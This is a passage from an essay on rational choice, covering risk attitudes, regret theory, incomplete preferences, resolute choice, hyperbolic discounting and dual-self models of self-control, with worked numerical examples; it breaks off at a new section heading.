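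A chooser like this has to decide whether to evaluate gambles separately or together. A fair coin toss that either loses them $100 or wins them $200 is worth −$25 to them, so they refuse it. Two tosses as a package are worth −$12.50, but three are worth about $9.38, so they would accept three together while refusing each of them alone. An expected-utility maximiser who values every dollar equally counts each toss as worth $50, whether alone or in a package. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that over a long run of independent and fairly moderate gambles, maximising expected utility is likely to bring the highest total. Buchak's chooser can share that advantage only by considering the gambles together.

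A similar difficulty arises with the prizes themselves. A million dollars may lead to a happy retirement or to years of family lawsuits. Suppose that each prize turns out half a unit better or worse than its stated utility, with equal chances. With r(p) = p², the "certain" million is then worth 0.75 and the risky option about 0.79. In the second choice, the riskier option is still worth more, at −0.185 compared with −0.189. The chooser therefore takes the risk both times, and the Allais pattern disappears. An expected-utility maximiser's choices stay the same, because the average utility of each prize is unchanged.

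In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) responds to Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg, who had questioned how well the theory handles the Allais choices. If someone insists that they do think of the million as a final outcome, then what they should choose depends on how far ahead they look, which is odd.

### Regret

Another thing people may care about is how their result compares with what they would have got from the option they turned down. Regret theory builds this comparison into the choice. In the form used by Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023), in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet*, a person prefers A to B when

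Σ P(a, b) × g(u(a) − u(b)) > 0.

P(a, b) is the probability that A would pay a while B would pay b. The function g converts the difference in utility into the strength of the person's relief or regret. If g multiplies the difference by a constant, the person maximises expected utility. To produce the Allais choices, g must give one large difference more weight than the same difference split into two parts. Cubing does this, since 2³ = 8 while 1³ + 1³ = 2.

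Strong feelings about large differences can have strange results. Suppose someone will draw one of three tickets, values every dollar equally and cubes the differences:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 | $20 | $30 |
| B | $20 | $30 | $10 |
| B plus $1 | $21 | $31 | $11 |

A and B offer the same chances of the same prizes. B pays $10 more than A on two tickets and $20 less on the third. Cubed, these differences sum to 1,000 + 1,000 − 8,000, which is negative, so the person prefers A. Adding a dollar to every prize in B doesn't change that preference, since 1,331 + 1,331 − 6,859 is also negative. But B plus $1 dominates A, so this person violates dominance, a rule that even Allais accepted.

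Loomes, Starmer and Sugden (1992) tested both predictions. They found clear evidence that people choose dominated options where regret theory predicts they will. But when two options offered the same chances of the same prizes, people's choices fitted expected utility theory, with no sign of the predicted preference. This is a problem for regret theory, because both predictions rest on the same assumption that people dislike large regrets. Something other than regret may have contributed to the dominated choices.

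The same tickets can also produce circular preferences. If a third option, C, pays $30, $10 and $20, the person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan avoid this by assuming that a separate draw settles each option. A, B and C are then the same lottery, so the person is indifferent among them. They prove that with separate draws, regret-based preferences respect dominance, and that they are transitive if the feeling of regret grows exponentially with the difference in utility. The Allais choices remain possible, but in one version of the model they disappear when the chooser starts with more than about $21,000, which may help explain why experiments don't always find them.

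However, the draws aren't separate in Savage's version of the problem, where one ticket determines what both options pay. Tickets 12 to 100 then pay the same whichever option the person takes, so they cause no regret, and the first eleven tickets offer the same comparison in both choices. Someone who cared only about avoiding regret would have no reason to choose differently in the second choice than in the first. People can reasonably want to avoid regret, but that can't justify the Allais choices when they see the prizes laid out ticket by ticket.

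### Options that a person can't rank

People may also reasonably have no preference between two options. In the example of the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, an extra dollar didn't settle the choice. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the small-improvement argument.

Joseph Raz takes this pattern to show that the values involved have no common measure. Ruth Chang argues that such options can still be compared. In her view they are "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

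A sceptic can reply that you have a preference and just don't know what it is. If you can't tell which of two suitcases is heavier, adding a gram to one won't help, but one of them may still weigh more. This is a fair explanation of many cases, but it is less convincing when there is nothing left to find out, as when someone has tasted both the coffee and the tea and still has no preference.

We can represent such a person with several utility functions, and say that they prefer one option to another only if every function ranks it higher. Suppose the egg scores 10 and the album 8 on a function that gives more weight to beauty, and the egg scores 8 and the album 10 on one that gives more weight to memories. Adding a dollar to the egg barely changes its scores, so the functions still rank the two differently. A bonus that adds 3 raises the egg's scores to 13 and 11, above the album's 8 and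 10, so the person now prefers the egg with the bonus. The person's preferences violate completeness, even though each function satisfies all four axioms. They can still avoid a sure loss by following a rule like Thornley's.

Leaving some options unranked can even be useful. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* asks whether every mind would become an expected-utility maximiser as it got smarter. One commenter on the essay compares life to designing a vase that should be strong, light, cheap, large and beautiful. Designers don't really know how much strength they would give up for beauty until they can hold a few different vases. If they decided at the start how much each quality counts and let a computer find the best vase, they would settle the question before they had learned what they wanted.

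### Fair shares of luck

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant rejects the independence axiom because it can conflict with fairness. In his example, a married couple must decide where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. His preference is stronger, so they choose Boston. Then he learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would love and she would like about as much as Boston. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because the 80% chance of California already favors him.

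One rule that leads to this decision is to multiply the partners' expected utilities. Suppose the wife's utilities are 1 for Atlanta and 0.5 for the other two places, while the husband's are 0.2 for Atlanta, 0.5 for Boston and 1 for California. With no job in prospect, Boston beats Atlanta by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 1 × 0.2 = 0.2. With the 80% chance of California, planning on Atlanta as the alternative gives

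(0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) × (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.6 × 0.84 = 0.504,

while planning on Boston gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed the couple's ranking, so they violate independence. Garrabrant thinks it can make sense for one person to treat their own competing desires in this way.

The same thing can happen in a market without anyone intending to be fair. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* credits Garrabrant with the observation that people who care a lot about some event may spend their money preparing for it, which leaves them with less influence over what the economy produces if it doesn't happen. What the economy produces in that case therefore depends on how likely the event was.

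### Putting the value into the outcome

Defenders of independence can accept all these values and count them as part of the outcomes, just as bitter regret can count as part of winning nothing. The philosopher John Broome defended this reply but proposed a limit so that it couldn't be used to justify any preferences at all. Under his rule, we may treat two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to prefer one to the other.

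But regret doesn't explain every case. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes someone near the end of their life who faces the Allais choices on behalf of their children. The draw will take place after the person's death, and the children will never know how it was done. Nobody will feel any regret, yet a cautious parent might still make Allais's choices. To reconcile these choices with the axiom, we would have to describe the bad outcome as "nothing, after taking an avoidable risk". This would put an attitude to the whole gamble into the description of one outcome, where it doesn't refer to anything that anyone feels or receives.

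Broome's limit stops the theory from becoming empty, but it means we have to decide whether it is reasonable to care about avoidable risk before we can tell whether the Allais choices are consistent. The choices satisfy the axioms if caring about avoidable risk is reasonable, and violate them otherwise. So a defender of expected utility theory can't use the axioms to show that caring about security is unreasonable.

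### One decision tree and three choosers

People with these values can run into trouble when a decision has several stages. Take the first Allais choice, but let the person draw a ticket before choosing:

- Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million at once.
- Tickets 1 to 11 lead to a choice between $1 million for certain and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.

Before the draw, someone with r(p) = p² and the utilities 0, 1 and 2 would plan to take the certain million, because the whole game is worth 1 to them with that plan and 0.9901 if they plan to gamble. After they draw a low ticket, the gamble is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, while the certain million is still worth 1. If they consider only what can still happen, they will abandon their plan and gamble.

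Now suppose that before the draw someone offers to remove the later choice for $5,000, so that the person gets a million whichever ticket they draw. If utility rises evenly up to a million, paying the fee leaves them with 0.995. What they do depends on how they plan:

| Type of chooser | How they plan | What they do | Value before the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Picks the plan that looks best now, without asking whether they will keep to it | Declines the offer, then gambles | 0.9901 |
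| Sophisticated | Predicts their later choices and plans around them | Pays the $5,000 | 0.995 |
| Resolute | Picks the best plan and keeps to it | Declines the offer, then takes the million | 1 |

The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the theory of resolute choice in 1990. *On The Independence Axiom*, an online essay that defends violations of independence, also favours resolute choice, but claims that sophisticated choosers are safe from money pumps because they never abandon a plan. Sophisticated choosers never pay to make a change and then pay again to undo it, but in this game they pay $5,000 for a million dollars they could have had for free.

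Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that a person must satisfy independence if they carry out their plans and, at each point, consider only what can still happen. Resolute choosers reject the second condition. Critics ask why the other 89 tickets should still matter to a person who has a low ticket and prefers the gamble, since those tickets can no longer affect them.

Sometimes we clearly should look back. Suppose the mother tosses a coin to decide which child gets a treat, and Ben wins. If she considers only what can still happen, she faces the same choice as before and should prefer another toss to giving Ben the treat. The same would be true after every toss. But she gives Ben the treat because Abbie has had her chance. Similarly, the husband who didn't get the job in California can accept Atlanta because he had a good chance of something better.

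The gambler has a weaker reason to consider outcomes that can no longer happen, because they owe nothing to anyone who might have drawn a different ticket. Their only reason is that a policy of keeping to their plans serves their attitude to risk better than reconsidering every time. So resolute choice seems easier to justify when the value at stake is fairness than when it is security.

### Does consistency cost people their values?

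Two usual conclusions about idealised agents are that they remove their inconsistencies, becoming expected-utility maximisers, and that they keep their goals. These conclusions conflict if some violations of expected utility express what people value. Suppose the person with r(p) = p² could take a pill that changed their risk function to r(p) = p. Their new self would turn down a sure $40 for an even chance of $100. By their present values that gamble is worth $25, so the pill would cost them $15 on this choice. An agent that judges the future by its present goals would refuse the pill, for the same reason that the paperclip maker refused to start caring about thumbtacks.

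A commenter on *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* argues that goal preservation should protect many kinds of value, including values about how to act and about what happens in the distant future. An attitude to risk could be one of these values.

People who recommend the pill can answer that inconsistency also costs money. Suppose the person is bad at keeping to plans and often pays a dollar to avoid their own later choices. If they do this more than fifteen times for every choice like the one between $40 and the toss, the pill saves them more than it costs. (Adding up the costs this way is only approximate for someone who cares about the spread of the total.) By their present values, they should then give up their caution, just as an agent might adopt a desire for revenge because it deters enemies. The conflict would disappear because they met such situations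 so often, so someone who seldom met them should not take the pill.

Learning to keep to a plan would be better still, if the person could do it. In the game with the tickets, the pill would make them gamble, and by their present values that is worth only 0.9901, no more than the naive chooser gets. Resolute choice is worth 1. Omohundro's argument that agents will get rid of anything that wastes their resources therefore doesn't show that they must become expected-utility maximisers, because an agent that could stick to its plans could stop the waste without changing its attitude to risk.

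The conflict also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If "took an avoidable risk" can be part of an outcome, the cautious person may already be maximising expected utility, and the pill has no inconsistency to remove. If outcomes are only sums of money, the person violates the theory, but the pill would replace something they value. Either way, consistency alone gives them no reason to take it.

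Other violations need different treatment. When Savage changed his second answer, he was acting on a standard he already held, so he became more consistent without giving up anything he valued. The case is less clear for someone with incomplete preferences. If they can't rank the egg against the album, they could adopt either way of weighing beauty against memories, and neither would make them choose something they now consider worse. Their present values therefore permit either weighting but favour neither. They may do better to wait, like the designer who hasn't yet seen the vases.

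We should also be careful about treating people who have trained themselves to maximise expected utility as evidence of what everyone would want on reflection. *Is “VNM-agent” one of several options, for what minds can grow up* suggests that the theory may be partly self-fulfilling. People who think a rational mind must maximise expected utility try to do so themselves, and get better at it. If they had admired a different model, they might have got better at following that one, and found it just as hard to see why anyone would want to change.

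## The view that a person is not a single agent

People's values often change from one day to the next, but the case against the pill relied on the cautious person's present values and so assumed they were fairly stable. Someone may decide in the morning not to drink that evening, drink anyway, and regret it the next morning. Some economists and psychologists explain this as a disagreement between parts of a person, or between the person at different times, each of which may be consistent on its own.

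### Rewards that reverse as they draw near

The psychiatrist George Ainslie argues that people discount delayed rewards hyperbolically. In the simplest version of this idea,

value = amount / (1 + k × delay),

where k measures how impatient the person is. Suppose k is 1 per day, and the person can have either 50 on a certain day or 100 three days after that:

| When the person compares them | Value of the 50 | Value of the 100 |
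|---|---|---|
| On the day the 50 is due | 50/1 = 50 | 100/4 = 25 |
| Two days before | 50/3 ≈ 16.7 | 100/6 ≈ 16.7 |
| Ten days before | 50/11 ≈ 4.5 | 100/14 ≈ 7.1 |

Suppose a person can choose between a reward of 50 and a reward of 100 that comes three days later, and values each by dividing it by one plus the delay in days. When the 50 is ten days away, the person prefers to wait for the 100. Once the 50 is less than two days away, they prefer it, although the rewards are the same and they have learned nothing new. The three extra days multiply the divisor by four when the 50 is available now, but only by about 1.27 when it is ten days away.

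Under exponential discounting, as in the models of self-modifying agents, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, here called δ. If the 50 is t days away, the value of the 100 divided by the value of the 50 is

100δ^(t+3) / 50δ^t = 2δ³.

The t cancels out, so the ranking is the same at every distance. A person always waits if their δ is above about 0.79 and never waits if it is below that. An exponential discounter can therefore be extremely impatient without ever reversing a preference.

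In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz proved that if the weight people give a future date depends on how far off it is, only exponential discounting guarantees that they will stick to their plans. Strotz explains that the importance of 1958 relative to 1957 has to be the same in 1957 as it was in 1956. Giving extra weight to a particular calendar date doesn't make plans inconsistent. Someone who especially wants champagne on their birthday can plan for it, because the birthday stays on the same date as it approaches.

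### A family of brothers

Strotz sees nothing obviously irrational in a person whose plans change in this way, as long as they take the changes into account. People who don't notice the problem become spendthrifts, always planning to start saving next month. Those who do notice can precommit, which means restricting or penalising their own later choices. Ten days ahead, the person in the example would accept a cut in the larger reward from 100 to 64 to guarantee getting it, since 64/14 is still slightly more than 50/11. Without a guarantee, they can plan around their later choice, like the sophisticated chooser in the ticket game, by expecting to take the 50 and not making promises that depend on having the 100.

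Strotz had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although the nine-month schedule would have let him earn interest. He thought people would precommit more often if they were more certain about their future tastes and opportunities.

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and compared a person to a family of brothers who share the income from an estate. Each year the eldest decides how to divide it, then dies, and the next brother takes over. Every brother cares about the others, but weighs their interests differently. The brother in charge may set up a trust that his successors can't undo, or he may be especially generous to his favourites while he still can. Working out what the family as a whole wants raises the old problem of comparing different people's interests, and Strotz thought the same problem arises for a person over time.

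### The planner and the doers

Treating a person as a series of selves raises the question of why the earlier selves should get their way. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, illustrate this objection with a man who, at three in the afternoon, prefers fish for dinner but knows he will prefer meat at dinnertime. It is rational for him to buy fish only if the afternoon preference is in some sense the right one. In their second example, a man always orders too much when he is hungry and can smell the kitchen. Phoning in his order at three seems sensible because he recognises that hunger distorts his judgement of how much he can eat.

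Shefrin and Thaler add a planner to Strotz's series of selves. In their model, each period has a doer, who controls that period's spending and cares only about it. The planner cares about how satisfied all the doers are. Suppose someone has $100 for two months, and each doer's satisfaction is the square root of what they spend. The first doer would spend all $100, for a total satisfaction of 10. A planner who counts both months equally would spend $50 in each, for a total of about 14.1.

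Shefrin and Thaler compared a person to a firm whose managers and employees want different things, and they expected people to control themselves with methods similar to those firms use. One of their examples is the Christmas club, a savings account that for many years paid no interest. It makes little sense as an investment, but it keeps the doer from spending the money before December.

The model has been influential. Shefrin (2025) describes the version published in 1981 as the first formal economic model of a mind with two systems, an idea Kahneman later applied to decisions in general. The model describes a different failing from that of people who save effort by thinking less. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017), in its account of Thaler's work, points out that self-control problems can stop people from carrying out the best plan even when they can work out what it is.

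Not every lapse shows that a person has a second set of goals. Embrey (2019), in *A Review of Economic Dual-Self Modelling*, distinguishes people who consider the future but give it little weight from people who sometimes act without considering it at all. If a man eats a bag of crisps without noticing, the lapse may simply be a mistake, with no doer whose interests anyone has to respect.

### Bargains with later selves

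Ainslie thinks people can control themselves without a separate planner. They do it by making personal rules, which work as bargains between the present self and later ones. People keep these rules because they treat what they do today as evidence of what they will do next time.

Suppose a person must choose between 50 now and 100 in three days, and the same choice comes up every four days. If they consider only today's choice, they take the 50, because the 100 has a present value of only 25. But suppose they believe that taking the 50 today means they will take it every time, and that waiting today means they will always wait. They are then choosing between two series of rewards. Over 21 choices, the smaller rewards have a total present value of about 90.8 and the larger ones about 91.1, so the person waits. With 20 choices or fewer, they would still take the 50. Adding choices together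 wouldn't change an exponential discounter's mind, because they would prefer the same option in every choice in the series.

A review of Ainslie's *Breakdown of Will* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews illustrates the problem with Cheever, a drinker who makes plans in the morning and wrecks them in the afternoon. He has to get through the hours when he prefers drink. A rule against drinking helps if he believes that one drink this afternoon will lead to drinking on many afternoons.

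This makes rules fragile. The drinker can tell himself that today is a special occasion, so drinking today doesn't predict what he will do later. If he gives in on an ordinary day, he has less reason to trust himself on the next. *Willpower and Personal Rules* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2004) attributes the effect of such precedents to imperfect memory. People forget how strong a past temptation felt, so they judge their willpower by what they did. This explanation doesn't require several selves, since a single agent with imperfect memory could reason the same way.

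### A committee with vetoes

The parts of a person might also exist side by side. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, imagines a committee that orders pizza and changes its order only if every member agrees. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms. Both will accept either topping in place of plain cheese. But once they have one topping, the member who wants it will veto a swap for the other.

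The committee's joint preferences are incomplete, like those of the person who couldn't rank the egg against the album. Its final choice depends on which topping someone offers first. Yet no series of trades can return it to where it started at a loss, because it never accepts a change that makes a member worse off. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any preferences without cycles over a finite set of options, and suggests that human behaviour is closer to a committee's choices than to a single maximiser's.

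A commenter on the essay doubts that people work by unanimous agreement, since someone struggling with their own will seems more like the site of a tug-of-war. Wentworth's theorem doesn't settle this, because choices that a committee could have produced may have come about some other way. Similarly, a utility function can fit the choices of someone who doesn't calculate utilities.

Wentworth later changed his mind about how stable such committees are. In *Why Not Subagents*, two friends who share a pizza rate three toppings as follows:

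| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose they are equally likely to be offered either swap. If both use their vetoes, they end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If they agree beforehand to give up these vetoes, they get anchovy or pepperoni instead, and the averages rise to 2.5 for David and 2 for John. As a pair, they now rank pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If one swap is more likely to be offered than the other, they may need to give up a veto only with a certain probability, so that neither loses on average.

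A deal like David and John's would be an attractive model for self-improvement, because a person could become more consistent without any part of them losing. But David and John are both present to make the deal, can keep it, and expect the same offers. When a person's morning self and evening self conflict, the evening self isn't there to agree, and the morning self may not be able to make it keep a deal.

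### Whose goals should a person preserve?

In the argument for goal preservation, an agent's goals stay the same unless it changes them, so it doesn't matter when the agent consults them. For a hyperbolic discounter, the timing matters a great deal. Ten days before the 50 is due, the person wants a lock that forces them to wait, but on the day itself they want to break it, and both times they are protecting the goals they have that day.

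Removing the inconsistency doesn't settle which goals should take priority. With k at 1 per day, the first day of delay halves a reward's value, while the eleventh lowers it by about 8%. If the person instead halved every reward's value for each day of delay, the 100 would be worth 12.5 when the 50 became available three days earlier, and they would always take the 50. If they lowered the value by a twelfth each day, the 100 would be worth about 77, and they would always wait. Either change would make them consistent. Strotz asked which rate we should teach people to use, and admitted that he had raised more questions than he could answer.

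He suggested trusting people's decisions about the distant future and worrying about those that bring immediate pleasure at a later cost. Shefrin and Thaler reply that nothing in his model supports this, and that it reflects his own view that short-run impatience is a fault. They think the person deciding usually shares that view. This is convincing for the man who orders too much, since he could accept at any hour that he shouldn't pay for food he can't eat. But the man who prefers meat at dinner may have no similar reason to favour fish.

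*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971), offers a different way to pick out a person's own goals. It separates first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or not to have certain desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants not to want it. Frankfurt was writing about free will, and he holds that the addict lacks it because the desire that moves him isn't the one he wants to be moved by (quoted in lecture notes from Pomona College). If we apply this to self-improvement, the addict who takes a cure is preserving the goals he identifies with. The idea gives no guidance for a wanton, Frankfurt's term for someone who may have conflicting desires but doesn't care which one moves him to act (explained in notes on MIT OpenCourseWare).

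But second-order desires are still desires, and it isn't obvious why they should have authority over the desires they are about. They can also change from hour to hour. At a party, the drinker may want to drink and also want to be the kind of relaxed person who drinks.

*Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) distinguishes desiring something from valuing it, which means judging it to be good. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, though he sees nothing good in doing so. This desire gives him a reason only to get rid of it, which a cold shower would do as well as violence. If he could delete such desires, he would lose nothing he values.

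Watson's other examples show why this can't justify everything a planner might do. One man chooses celibacy because he thinks it will suit him best, though he admits he is giving up something worthwhile. Another thinks his sexual desires are the work of the devil and sees no value in keeping them. By his own values, the second man should welcome a pill that removed them, but many people would think his values needed correcting instead. Watson also notes that we value some activities only because we have an appetite for them. A dieter who eliminated hunger to eat less would also lose much of what they like about dinner.

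The planning part of a person therefore needs some further justification for being in charge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy*, anyone who forms an intention has to treat their own judgement as authoritative. This applies equally to an intention formed in the afternoon and one formed at dinner, so it doesn't give the earlier one priority. The planner considers every period, while a doer considers only one. That is a good reason to follow the planner about savings, but a weaker one when the planner has misjudged how much a pleasure will matter once it arrives. For example, people who put off every holiday until retirement may be planning consistently but still be wrong to wait.

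### One agent who dislikes temptation

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer explain self-control without dividing the person. In their example, a woman who isn't hungry in the morning would rather have a vegetarian lunch than a hamburger, but knows that she will crave the hamburger at lunchtime. So she chooses a vegetarian restaurant. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, treat this as a preference between menus, and give a menu A the value

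U(A) = max[u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

where x and y can each be any dish on the menu. Here u measures how much she wants a dish when she can commit to it in advance, and v measures how tempting it is. At lunch she chooses the dish with the highest u + v. The difference between the highest v on the menu and the v of the dish she chooses is the cost of self-control.

Suppose the vegetarian dish has a u of 10 and a v of 0, and the hamburger has a u of 4. Its v depends on how strong the craving is:

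| Menu | Mild craving (v = 3) | Strong craving (v = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Vegetarian dish only | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 − 3 = 7 | 12 − 8 = 4 |
| Hamburger only | 7 − 3 = 4 | 12 − 8 = 4 |

A diner with a mild craving for a hamburger orders the vegetarian dish from the full menu, but would have been happier if the hamburger had not been on it. If her craving is strong, she orders the hamburger, and the full menu is worth no more to her than a menu with only the hamburger. In both cases she has a reason to remove the hamburger from the menu, which an ordinary expected-utility maximiser never has in a choice like this.

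Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a person's ranking of menus fits their formula if and only if it satisfies four axioms. Three are the usual axioms of expected utility theory, applied to menus. The fourth, Set Betweenness, says that if she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, she likes the two combined no more than A and no less than B. Her preferences don't change between morning and lunch, and she knows all along how the hamburger will affect her.

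The same approach can explain why people switch from the 100 to the 50. The smaller reward tempts them only when they can have it immediately, so they choose it then but not when both rewards are far off. In *Self Control, Revealed Preference and Consumption Choice*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2002) report that their model can produce all the behaviour that time-inconsistent models do over a finite number of periods, and that it also allows people to resist temptation.

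If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, much of the puzzle about whose goals to preserve disappears. The woman has one set of preferences, and by those she is better off when the hamburger is off the menu. In Strotz's account, removing it helps her morning self at the expense of her lunchtime self, so we can't say that she is better off overall. But Gul and Pesendorfer infer u and v from how she ranks menus in the morning. Someone who thinks the lunchtime self has interests of its own will object that this settles the question by the morning self's preferences alone.

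### What could tell the accounts apart

Preference reversals alone don't show whether a person is several selves or a single agent, because both accounts can explain them. A willingness to precommit, which researchers have since measured in field trials, doesn't show this either. Strotz explains it as one self binding another, and Gul and Pesendorfer explain it as a single agent avoiding temptation. When the temptation is too strong to resist, the two accounts predict the same choices.

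The two accounts differ about temptations that people resist. In Strotz's account, someone who is certain to order the vegetarian dish has no reason to pay for a menu without the hamburger. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account, the woman with a mild craving would pay up to 3 units of utility to avoid having to resist. An experimenter would need to observe what people ordered as well as what they paid, because a person with no self-control costs who expected to give in half the time would value the full menu at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, as she does. Even if people who always resist turned out to pay, this would count only against Strotz's version of divided agency, since a planner who finds it hard work to restrain a doer would pay too.

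Another test is to add a third dish. In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, each dish has a fixed u + v, so adding a tempting dessert may lead the woman to order the dessert, but it can't make her switch from the vegetarian dish to the hamburger. Noor and Takeoka (2015), in *Menu-Dependent Self-Control*, argue that if choices come from an inner conflict, stronger temptations may reduce people's power to resist. A dessert she doesn't order could then make her less able to resist the hamburger. Such a switch would refute Gul and Pesendorfer's 2001 formula, but it wouldn't prove that she contains several agents, since Noor and Takeoka explain it by generalising that formula.

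Set Betweenness could also fail. Someone may cope with a menu of salad and cake, or of salad and crisps, but find all three together worse than either pair because the temptations add up. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge this possibility and set it aside to keep their model simple. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (2009) that the axiom is too restrictive as an account of temptation.

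The most direct test would be to ask people who are giving in to temptation whether they wish it weren't there. If Gul and Pesendorfer are right, the woman eating the hamburger should still agree that she would have been better off at the vegetarian restaurant. If Strotz is right, her lunchtime self should be glad that she didn't go there. Experimenters can't easily settle this by observing her choices, because an offer to let her buy a hamburger at the vegetarian restaurant would itself be a temptation. They would have to rely on what she tells them, and she may not judge her own preferences well while she is hungry.

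## The view that flawed people should not imitate an ideal agent

Someone who never craved hamburgers could have lunch anywhere. The woman who does crave them may agree that it would be better not to have the craving. But while she has it, she is better off at a vegetarian restaurant, because copying the other person's choice would make things harder for her.

Even if expected utility theory correctly describes how an ideal agent chooses, a person who is impatient, forgetful or quick to anger may do worse by acting as that agent would, or by coming to resemble it in one way but not in others. People who hold this view can accept the theory's axioms but deny that a person should do something just because an ideal agent would.

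### Copying an ideal self and taking its advice

*Internal Reasons* (Smith 1995) argues that what we have reason to do depends on what our ideal self would advise, not on what it would do. The paper uses a version of Watson's example of a squash player who is so angry at losing that she couldn't stop herself from hitting her opponent if she walked over. A fully rational version of her would be calm, and would walk over and shake hands. If the real player copies this ideal self, she will hit her opponent. Her ideal self would want her, in her present state, to leave the court and calm down. In a review of the paper, Overton (1996) explains that I should ask what my better self would do if he were me, not what I would do if I were him.

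A fully informed and rational agent has no need to look anything up or practise reasoning, so the copying model seems to leave people with no reason to do the things that would make them more rational. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, describes this as a standard objection to the model.

Johnson (1997), in *Reasons and Advice for the Practically Rational*, defends the copying model and argues that it can easily accommodate Smith's criticisms. One way might be to count the anger as part of the situation. A rational person who knew she was about to lose her temper would also leave the court, so the two models would then give the same answer.

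Either way, we have to decide which of a person's failings to treat as fixed. Tubert proposes that the adviser take as given the person's abilities and any desires that don't rest on other desires. She uses Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants to drink from a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin. The adviser should ignore the wish to drink from this glass, which rests on a false belief, but should respect the wish for a gin and tonic.

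Under this test, an adviser considering the Allais choices should set aside the person's preference for the certain million if it comes from a slip in reasoning, but respect it if it comes from a basic desire for security. So the adviser can't avoid the dispute between Savage and Allais.

### Professor Procrastinate

The squash player can't control herself, but most people who fail to carry out a good plan could have carried it out. Philosophers disagree much more about what these people should do than about what she should do.

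The standard example is Professor Procrastinate, which Holly Smith (then Holly Goldman) devised in 1978 and Jackson and Pargetter took up in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. If she agrees and writes the comments, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate job. If she agrees but doesn't write them, the student will get no job. Procrastinate is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to, she won't.

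Possibilists say she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action open to her. Actualists say she should decline, because the outcome would actually be better if she declined than if she agreed.

Christopher Woodard applies the question to self-interest. Smith, who is a little afraid of flying, would do best to buy a plane ticket and board. But if he buys the ticket, he won't board. Possibilism implies that he should buy it anyway, which is hard to believe. The main objection to possibilism is that following it can lead to the worst result. Possibilists reply that Smith should buy the ticket and board, but if he won't board, he should keep his money.

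They also distinguish what a person should do from what a friend should tell them. Fred Feldman imagines a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, we should say "left", even though that advice is false. Similarly, a friend who tells Procrastinate to decline may be giving useful advice that misdescribes her obligation. This is awkward for Smith's account of reasons, because advice can be worth giving for its effects even if it is false.

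The main objection to actualism is that it excuses bad conduct. Procrastinate escapes a duty to help the student merely because she is disposed not to help. In a more extreme case, a murderer is able to avoid killing anyone today or tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Actualists have to say that he should kill someone today.

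Jackson and Pargetter soften this by letting the answer depend on which options we compare. Procrastinate should agree and write the comments if we compare whole courses of action, but she should decline if we compare only agreeing and declining. They therefore deny that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. She can still avoid doing wrong, because if she agreed and wrote the comments, it would no longer be true that she ought to have declined.

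Possibilism can excuse people too. Suppose Apathetic Andy could spend tonight either playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, which he finds tedious, and could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way. The two courses are equally good overall, but he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to allow him to play video games, since that is part of one of the best courses open to him. Actualists say that he should read Singer, so in this case taking his weakness into account gives him a reason to work on it.

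A third group, the securitists, take as given only those later actions that a person's present intentions can't change. On their view, Procrastinate should decline if she would put off the comments whatever she decided today. But she has no excuse for declining if she would fail to write them only because she agreed insincerely, and a sincere decision today would lead her to write them.

Timmerman instead describes a practical "ought" that accounts for people's shortcomings, so that a person sometimes ought to do something wrong now to keep themselves from doing something worse later. This seems more useful for self-improvement, because it lets people plan around a fault without approving of it.

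It also lets them use probabilities. Suppose the result for the student is worth 10 if Procrastinate agrees and writes the comments, 6 if she declines, and 0 if she agrees but doesn't write them. If she has a 30% chance of writing them after agreeing, agreeing has an expected value of 3, so she should decline. She should agree only if the chance is above 60%. If telling a colleague about the deadline would raise the chance to 90%, she should do that and agree, which would have an expected value of 9. The danger is in treating the 30% as fixed when she could change it.

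### When fixing one fault makes things worse

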